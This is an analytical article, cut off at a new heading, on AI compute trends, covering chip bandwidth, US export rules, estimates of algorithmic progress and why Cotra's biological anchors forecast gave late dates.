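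Recent changes in the chips themselves, rather than in their number, can explain why total bandwidth has recently grown faster than total arithmetic (4.1× against 3.4×). Buying a million H200s instead of a million H100s would raise total bandwidth by 43% without changing total FLOP/s. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the H100 and 2.25 times its 8-bit speed. These changes partly reversed the shift from the A100 to the H100, when arithmetic grew much faster than bandwidth. The result also depends on precision. The B200 at 4 bits does 4.5 times as many operations per second as the H100 at 8 bits, so by this measure arithmetic is again growing faster than bandwidth.

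Total HBM bandwidth is itself a proxy that can miss part of the market. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chips from Groq and Cerebras keep their memory on the processor. A Groq chip has no HBM but moves 150 terabytes per second, nearly 19 times as much as a B200. On-chip memory is fast but small, so a large model needs many such chips. Epoch AI's total leaves out both companies and counts shipped chips whether or not anyone has installed them.

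### Export rules

US regulators had to choose a proxy for chip capability when they limited exports to China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. NVIDIA then sold the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. A year later, the department dropped the link threshold and used total processing performance (FLOP/s times the bit length of the operation) and that figure per square millimetre of chip.

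NVIDIA responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which the rules began to cover a chip of its density, and less than a sixth of the H100's. Its memory was larger and faster than the H100's, so on the 70-billion-parameter model it can generate 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with the H100's 48. However, it takes almost seven times as long to process a prompt and is poorly suited to training. The rules therefore restricted work limited by arithmetic but had little effect on generating replies, just as inference was becoming a large share of AI computing.

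Regulators then turned to memory. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of HBM stacks sold on their own, based on their bandwidth per square millimetre. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion, but the government agreed to license H20 sales that summer.

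The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval of sales to China for chips with both total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at about 16,000 and 4.8 terabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, and a chip with the H200's arithmetic and the B200's memory would be ruled out by its bandwidth alone. The rule also caps China's H200 purchases at half of cumulative US sales, and Epoch AI, citing Bloomberg, puts that cap at up to a million chips.

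Neither threshold counts memory size, although that is most of the difference between the H200 and the H100 in the batching example. The bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM stacks. A Groq-style chip would therefore score zero on it, even though it would move data much faster than the B200, which the rule excludes.

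## How is software progress counted as extra compute, and can the count be trusted?

Growth in effective compute comes from better hardware, bigger budgets and software progress. Most forecasts treat software progress as one more growth rate to multiply in. That is safe only if a method's advantage is the same at every scale, and recent experiments suggest that the largest advantages vary with scale.

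### The compute-equivalent gain

If a new training method B needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match a run of C FLOP with an old method A, then f is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. The gain is a single number only under certain conditions. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, usually falls toward a floor E as a power of compute:

loss of A = E + a × C^(−α)

loss of B = E + b × C^(−β)

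Suppose B trains on X FLOP. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that A would need gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × X^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents α and β are equal, X cancels and the gain is the same for every run. If β is larger than α, B's advantage over A grows with compute.

A forecaster who multiplies the gains of several methods also assumes that they do not interfere with one another.

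### The estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured software progress directly for image classifiers. They retrained open-source versions of well-known networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, growing about 1.7× a year, while Moore's law would have given 11× over the same seven years.

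The figure is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Other tasks gave much faster rates, such as 61× in three years for translation. Hernandez and Brown thought their method undercounts progress, because it measures only from when someone first reaches the target and ignores the advances that made the target reachable. They multiplied the 25-fold gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* and got a 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute. Ajeya Cotra later drew on their work for her biological anchors forecast.

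The measured rate of progress depends even more on the performance target than on the task. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell. For 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, a 2.9-fold reduction per year. For 88%, which only the newest models had reached, it halved every 0.67 months, a roughly 250,000-fold reduction per year.

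*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) avoids picking a target by fitting one equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the size of its training data, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially over time. Training compute is about six times the product of parameters and data, so the two efficiency trends combine into one for compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×).

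The best-known number from this work is a 22,000-fold gain, which other papers often date to 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues got it by extrapolating their yearly rate from 2014 to 2023. They multiplied it by a million-fold growth in physical compute to get a 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute. They warned that their data contains no gain as large as 10,000×, and that some methods may help only at particular scales.

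Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a score that combines 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for software quality. To separate the two terms they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The small and large models in a family share a training recipe, so the difference between their scores shows what compute alone adds. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. Because k sits in the denominator of an exponent, small differences have large effects. The Llama 2 family gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

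Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

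MIRI's much higher figure, 16- to 60-fold a year, instead measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark level fell between 2023 and 2025. To produce it, Aaron Scher took a benchmark index and, for each level, recorded every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction for that level. The median reduction across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. Single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, because some lines are based on only a few models released within months of one another.

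This is the rate at which followers catch up. It exceeds the rate at which software improves the best models, for several reasons.

- Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model for 3% of the training compute, and such figures usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation makes an existing level cheaper but does not by itself produce a higher one.
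- The first model to reach a level may have got there through heavy spending on compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through those two models implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.
- Later developers can tune their models to benchmarks that everyone already uses, and can let a model reason for longer when it answers, which moves some of the cost from training to inference.

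The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting when a small company could afford today's best abilities. Using it to forecast the frontier gives too high a result. If a forecaster assumes growth of 16× a year instead of 6×, the estimate of effective compute will be 19 times too high after three years.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. His estimate is higher than his 2024 figure partly because it counts every stage of training, including the later stages that produced reasoning models.

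| Source | What the estimate tracks | Growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | compute for a given text-prediction loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | compute for a given benchmark score, leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each benchmark level | 16–60× | 2–200× |
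| Epoch AI, 2026 | overall judgement, all training stages | 10× | 2–50× |

MIRI's range goes with Scher's overall guess of 20× for the following year. These ranges are too wide to support a long extrapolation. Compounded over five years, the low end of Ho's 2026 range gives a 32-fold gain and the high end gives a 310 million-fold gain.

Ho himself found the middle of the range, 10× a year, suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek-V3's training was about a million times more efficient. Both are Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and no difference between their designs obviously explains a factor of a million.

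### Looking for the gain in the laboratory

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They first ran *ablations*, replacing one component of a small modern Transformer with an older or rival version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes gave small gains. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, a better optimizer by 1.67 and a better placement of the normalization step by 1.87. The schedule for adjusting the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

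These gains also did not multiply together. The team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that language researchers used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplication predicted a 3.55-fold gain and the experiment gave 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

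The total at small scale was about 76×, a factor of 290 below 22,000×, even after including estimates from other papers for better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) and mixture-of-experts designs (2×).

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gap of about 77×. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain grows as X^0.39, or about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. Undoing the later Transformer improvements barely changed the exponent, so the gain from those improvements stays roughly constant with scale.

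The other gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. A 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put most additional compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small training runs but differ more as runs get larger, so the gain from the correction increases with scale.

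At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the accounting looks like this:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms, and the top two rows make up 88% of the total. The product of all the factors is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and many small improvements might fill that gap.

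The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget in the table. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the curves fixed where they had data, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Two findings are firmer. The Transformer's lead grew within the tested range in direct measurements, and the two changes that depend on scale accounted for most of the total in every version of the calculation.

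The 88% may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as a constant 2×, also improves with scale. It cites one paper that puts the gain at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and another at 20× for 10^20 FLOP.

### The gain depends on the reference method

When a method's gain over an older one grows with scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on which old method a researcher measures from. Suppose method T's gain over an old method O is 100× at 10^20 FLOP and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Method M is T with one improvement that halves the compute needed at any scale. Each year, a company trains a model with M using ten times as much compute as the year before, and it invents nothing new.

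| Year | Training compute | Gain of M over O | Gain of M over T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 FLOP | 200× | 2× |
| 2 | 10^21 FLOP | 400× | 2× |
| 3 | 10^22 FLOP | 800× | 2× |
| 4 | 10^23 FLOP | 1,600× | 2× |

The company's software improves 2× a year when measured from O but not at all when measured from T. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with real methods. When compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1× a year, the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure may be projecting the shortcomings of LSTMs, which nobody has used at the frontier for years.

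### Who chooses how much compute

The statistical estimates have a separate problem. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers have the same software quality on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that software quality differs between developers, and that they choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are.

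Suppose the developers with the best methods train on modest amounts of data, while weaker rivals compensate with more. The equation then underestimates the effect of data, because models trained on little data perform better than that amount of data would explain. The estimated yearly progress is the effect of the date divided by the effect of data, so it comes out too high. If the best developers also train on the most data, the estimate comes out too low.

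Whitfill found a sign that the first case applies. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. On a first pass, that would make the estimated rate of progress nine times too high. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. The full ninefold correction also seems too strong. The rate is an exponent, so dividing it by nine would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly on small models.

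Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dates and data sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The method's estimate was 93% when the correlation between software quality and data size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He cautions against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much developers differ, but the simulations show that moderate selection can double the estimated rate or cut it by nearly two thirds. More data of the same kind would not fix this, but experiments in which researchers assign the compute would.

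### How much of it is data?

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. The statistical studies cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because a model that learns more from each word and a model trained on better text produce the same improvement in the fit. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and often to text generated by other models. They also pay billions of dollars for data, according to Epoch AI.

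In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable across different text collections. Six years of better data were equivalent to a 12.0× increase in compute, and six years of better recipes to a 3.7× increase.

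Here too, the two gains together were worth less than their product, at 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying them would give 44×. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both results can be true, because effects that add up in a score need not multiply in compute.

Their yearly rate is far below Ho and colleagues' 3×, and scale is one likely reason. Patel and Han point out that many recipe changes mainly keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Small experiments may instead overstate the gains from better data. A small model has little capacity and benefits from careful filtering, while a large one can absorb almost everything, and Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows. The same filtering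 may therefore be worth less than twelvefold at the frontier. Most of the text collections they tested are also selections from the same web crawl, and selection from a fixed stock cannot keep improving indefinitely.

### Counting the same compute twice

Many forecasts multiply growth in training compute by a fixed rate of software progress, often 3× a year. If part of the measured software progress came from running the same methods at larger scale, these forecasts count some of the compute growth a second time as software progress.

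Suppose measured software progress is 3× a year while compute grows 4.1× a year, and scale alone contributes a factor of 1.63 to the software figure, as Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers against LSTMs. New methods contribute the remaining 3/1.63, or 1.84×. The scale factor is about 4.1^0.35, so it shrinks when compute growth slows and falls to 1× when compute stops growing. The table compares yearly growth in effective compute under the usual forecast and under this model.

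| Situation | Reference method | Fixed 3× software rate | Scale-dependent gain | Forecast too high after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.1× a year | LSTM | 12.3× | 12.3× | no error |
| Compute grows 4.1× a year | today's Transformer | 12.3× | 7.5× | 11.5-fold |
| Compute growth slows to 2× | LSTM | 6.0× | 4.7× | 3.5-fold |
| Compute stops growing | LSTM | 3.0× | 1.8× | 11.5-fold |

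The fixed rate causes no error in the first row, so the mistake is easy to miss in historical data. The second row is wrong even though compute growth has not changed. Forecasters usually predict ability from effective compute by looking at how current models improve with compute. That curve already includes the advantage Transformers gain from scale, so adding a software rate measured from LSTMs counts that advantage twice.

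The 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper projected a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025. Forethought used the paper to estimate that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

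The difference matters for proposals to limit training runs. One draft international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP and projects that the compute needed for a given ability will fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would be equivalent to one using 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would be equivalent to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth as much, and the cap would hold back capabilities for longer.

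It also matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve software rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. Ho points out that the usual estimates of the returns to research effort assume software progress of 3× a year. Raising that to 10× makes a runaway acceleration look more likely. Crediting part of the progress to larger training runs makes it look less likely, and Ho now considers it less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list, as one reason to doubt a runaway acceleration, that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

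Software progress can continue when compute stops growing, even if it depends on scale. Forethought notes that each increase in scale may open up methods that looked useless on smaller models, so past gains at fixed compute could understate future ones. Developers can also improve their data without larger runs. Ho observed in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A forecaster who assumed no software growth for that year would have underestimated progress.

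## Why did the biological anchors forecast give such late dates?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast relied on the software rate that Hernandez and Brown measured on image classifiers. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was around 2050. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that by February 2026 most serious forecasts lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He blamed the gap mainly on Cotra's software rate. It was much too low, but her inputs show that it explains less of the late date than he claimed.

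### From anchors to a date

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She made six estimates, called *anchors*, each based on a biological quantity. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal brains since neurons first appeared. The other three assume a neural network on the scale of the brain and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn from, which runs from seconds to years. Longer tasks require more computation per training example.

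| Anchor | Median FLOP needed, 2020 methods | Software halves it every | Most that software can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000× |

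Cotra put the most weight on the three neural-network anchors. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

The remaining inputs, listed in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), determine how much compute a developer can afford. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until 2040 and grow more slowly after that, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

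1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, using Cotra's 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar.
2. Five years of software progress have cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 5.3 × 10^33 FLOP.
3. The requirement is still 1.4 million times larger than the affordable run, a gap of 20.4 doublings.
4. Each year, spending closes 0.5 of a doubling, cheaper hardware 0.4 and better software 0.5. At 1.4 doublings a year the gap closes in 14.6 years, around 2040.

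Cotra's model repeats this for the whole range of requirements and adds up the probabilities. Her best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In his 2022 review, Scott Alexander gives 2052 as the year the probability reaches 50%.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Some of her changes corrected the starting level of FLOP per dollar. Newer chips did two to three times as much work as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and utilization had risen from a third to about a half. Together, these changes give 6 to 13 times more compute per dollar, an increase that takes only two or three years at her growth rates.

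### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to cover AI systems that speed up AI research before they can do all of it. His report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures progress in effective compute. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much of it as AI that can do a fifth of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected developers to close that gap in about three years because the partly capable systems would attract money and do some of the research.

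According to Alexander, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson's growth rates before the feedback starts were still low, and he capped training at 10% of the world's computing power. With his original settings, this cap applies from about 2029, and physical training compute then grows only about 25% a year.

### The score card

John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025) compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates. The left column below follows from the settings Crox lists.

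| Growth a year | Davidson's original settings | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training compute | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | very slow | 1.35–1.6× |
| Physical training compute | about 1.9× | 4–5× |
| Software | about 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 12× |

Alexander drew on this score card but reported different totals. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7×. He wrote that both forecasters were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated software progress, which was 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected.

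The two versions of the forecast rate, 2.5× and 3.6× a year, differ, and the choice between them affects who or what is to blame for the late dates. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onward multiply to between 2.1× and 2.6× a year, close to Crox's 2.5×. Getting 3.6× from her price and software trends would require spending to grow about 2.1× a year, which fits only the years before 2025.

Cotra's hardware forecast was very good through 2025. Her original forecast, before her 2022 corrections, implies that $1 billion in 2025 buys roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 that year. Two errors seem to have cancelled out. Her FLOP per dollar was too low, since Epoch AI's estimate of the current value had already passed it by 2023, while her spending figure of $1 billion was probably too high. After 2025 she expected physical compute to grow only 1.9× a year.

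### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander puts the gap between 2020's models and the goal at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant annual growth factor G, closing it takes 12 / log10(G) years.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross | Year reached, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Crox, for Davidson's settings) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× (Alexander, for Cotra and Davidson) | 21.6 | 2041 |
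| 10.7× (Alexander, from Epoch AI) | 11.7 | 2031 |
| 12× (Crox, from Epoch AI) | 11.1 | 2031 |

Unlike the 3.6× rate, the 2.5× rate reproduces Cotra's median, which suggests that it better summarizes her forecast as a whole.

With Alexander's figures, software is clearly the larger error. Correcting it alone cuts the time to the crossing from 21.6 years to 13.0, while correcting physical compute alone cuts it only to 18.0. With Crox's figures, the expected slowdown in hardware and spending delayed the date almost as much as the software rate did. Correcting software alone cuts the time from 30.2 years to 15.8, and correcting physical compute alone cuts it to 16.8.

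### An old image classifier in place of the frontier

Cotra needed to know how fast the compute required for a transformative model was falling. Nobody had trained one, so she used a proxy: the compute needed to match AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown found had halved every 16 months. She also considered a 13-month halving time for linear programming software, and halving times of 13 to 36 months from a colleague's reading of an older study of six fields.

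She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but would make progress toward a transformative model indirectly, through methods developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need advances on several separate problems, such as vision and motor control. Both arguments were plausible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

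Cotra made a metric substitution error by using the rate of software progress in matching an old result as the rate at the frontier, and then slowed it further. Alexander argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, with most of the simple efficiency gains already made, whereas frontier tasks left more room for improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures fit this explanation, since the compute needed for the highest image accuracies fell many times faster than the compute needed for modest ones.

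The choice of proxy added more years to the forecast than the lengthening did. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, or 1.68× a year, Alexander's 21.6 years would have been 18.0. At 3× a year, it would have been 13.0.

Cotra's limits on total software savings complicate Alexander's claim that correcting the rate of software progress alone would nearly have fixed the forecast. For the medium-task anchor, she allowed software to save at most a factor of 1,000, a limit it reaches in 6.3 years at 3× a year. Physical compute has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 20.3 years in all at the 2.8× a year implied by Alexander's figures. Correcting the rate and leaving the limit in place would have shortened the forecast by little more than a year. Anyone who believed the faster rate would probably have raised the limit too, but that means changing two parameters.

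Cotra acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other component. She called the numbers "very much in flux" in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

The corrected rate is also disputed. Alexander's 3× comes from Epoch AI's studies of language models, which have the problems of selection, scale and data described in the previous section. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, and the leading language models of 2020 were already Transformers, so gains over older recurrent networks should not count. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4× a year from several kinds of evidence, "with substantial uncertainty". The table keeps Alexander's 3.6× growth in physical compute and changes only the software rate.

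| Software growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Cotra's forecast, as Alexander summarises it | 18.0 |
| 1.84× | 3× with the gain from scale against older networks removed | 14.7 |
| 3× | Epoch AI's estimate, used by Crox and Alexander | 11.7 |
| 4× | *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* | 10.4 |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 best guess | 7.7 |

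Every later estimate implies that Cotra's date is too late, but the error in this one input ranges from about three to ten years.

### Did the anchors matter?

Alexander argues that Cotra's strangest assumptions did little harm. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and a model that uses only the human brain anchor, with tasks that take hours to days, gives almost the same dates. Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less, because a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at 3.6× annual growth and by about one year at 10.7×.

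Crox's results are less favorable to the anchors. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made a second change and reports the effect of each.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios in which growth may slow | 2030 |

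The second change cut the requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, and followed Davidson's curve from there to 100%. He called this the more debatable of his two changes. This change alone moved the date by eight years, more than the growth rates did, so a good part of the correction comes from revising how much compute the goal needs, which is what the anchors were meant to estimate.

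Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the anchors in his 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines. He thought forecasters could learn very little about what engineers would need from the computation in brains or in evolution. He also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, making the calculation irrelevant.

Open Philanthropy's side replied that Yudkowsky was mostly criticising assumptions Cotra had not made. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. That defence is weaker for the early limit than for the late one, because Cotra's inputs gave only an 8% chance by 2030, which is about the median date in Crox's update.

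Alexander considers Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates basically right. As he reads it, human-level AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found a new method first, and deep learning did succeed quickly. But he sees no sign yet of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Critics answered that letting models reason for longer before they reply, which spread rapidly in 2024, was the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. Others thought it too small to count, because longer reasoning soon makes each task expensive. Longer reasoning changed how developers turn compute into ability, but they still relied on large neural networks and growing compute, so it only partly supports Yudkowsky's view.

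His stronger point was that the framework could produce almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and, as he remembers it, got a median of about 2030. Hadshar used the answers of superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, from a 2022 tournament and got a median of about 2090. The superforecasters expected software requirements to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did, but they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than the $40 million that GPT-4's run cost. Their faster software progress did not make up for their spending growth, which was too slow.

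### One bad parameter or a bad method?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that Cotra's calculation depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander disagrees because her hardware trend turned out not to be the problem. But he accepts nostalgebraist's broader complaint that one or two loosely estimated inputs determined the result. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the software forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers.

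Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He expected faster software progress than Cotra did, and he criticised her for using single values for growth rates but a wide distribution for the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) had made the same objection months earlier, although its author thought her hardware forecast too optimistic. A range of 2.5× to 12× for growth in effective compute would alone have spread the crossing date from 2031 to 2050. Because the rates were fixed, all the visible uncertainty came from the anchors, and an early date looked less likely than it should have.

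Critics of Alexander's half-defence went further and questioned whether one estimate should combine so many rough guesses. Multiplying guesses can work well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give a total error of less than fivefold. Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and averaging them helps only if the method used to generate them is sound. The critics most often criticised the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for nearly all the computation.

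Errors in growth rates are a more serious problem for this kind of estimate than strange anchors. If the correct software growth rate is 3× a year, Cotra's was too low by a factor of 2.3 each year, which compounds to about 18,000-fold over 11.7 years.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social expectations had set the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a better software rate, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter read her 2022 update as shortening the forecast through about five changes, none of which simply raised the software rate, and concluded that she had room to choose. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's was really the only study of its kind in 2020, and that the forecast would have been too late even if she had rounded their figure up. The arithmetic above supports him for the unrounded figure, which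 still gives 18 years, but it doesn't show whether she would have picked different anchors or a faster spending trend if 2030 had seemed a respectable answer at the time.

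## Does training compute predict how capable a model is?

Cotra and Davidson both assumed that a model trained on enough effective compute would have the abilities they were forecasting. Training compute predicts how accurately a model guesses the next word of a text, but it predicts performance on tasks less well. The link between compute and task performance weakened after 2024, when developers found ways to improve models that added little training compute.

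### From compute to loss, and from loss to tasks

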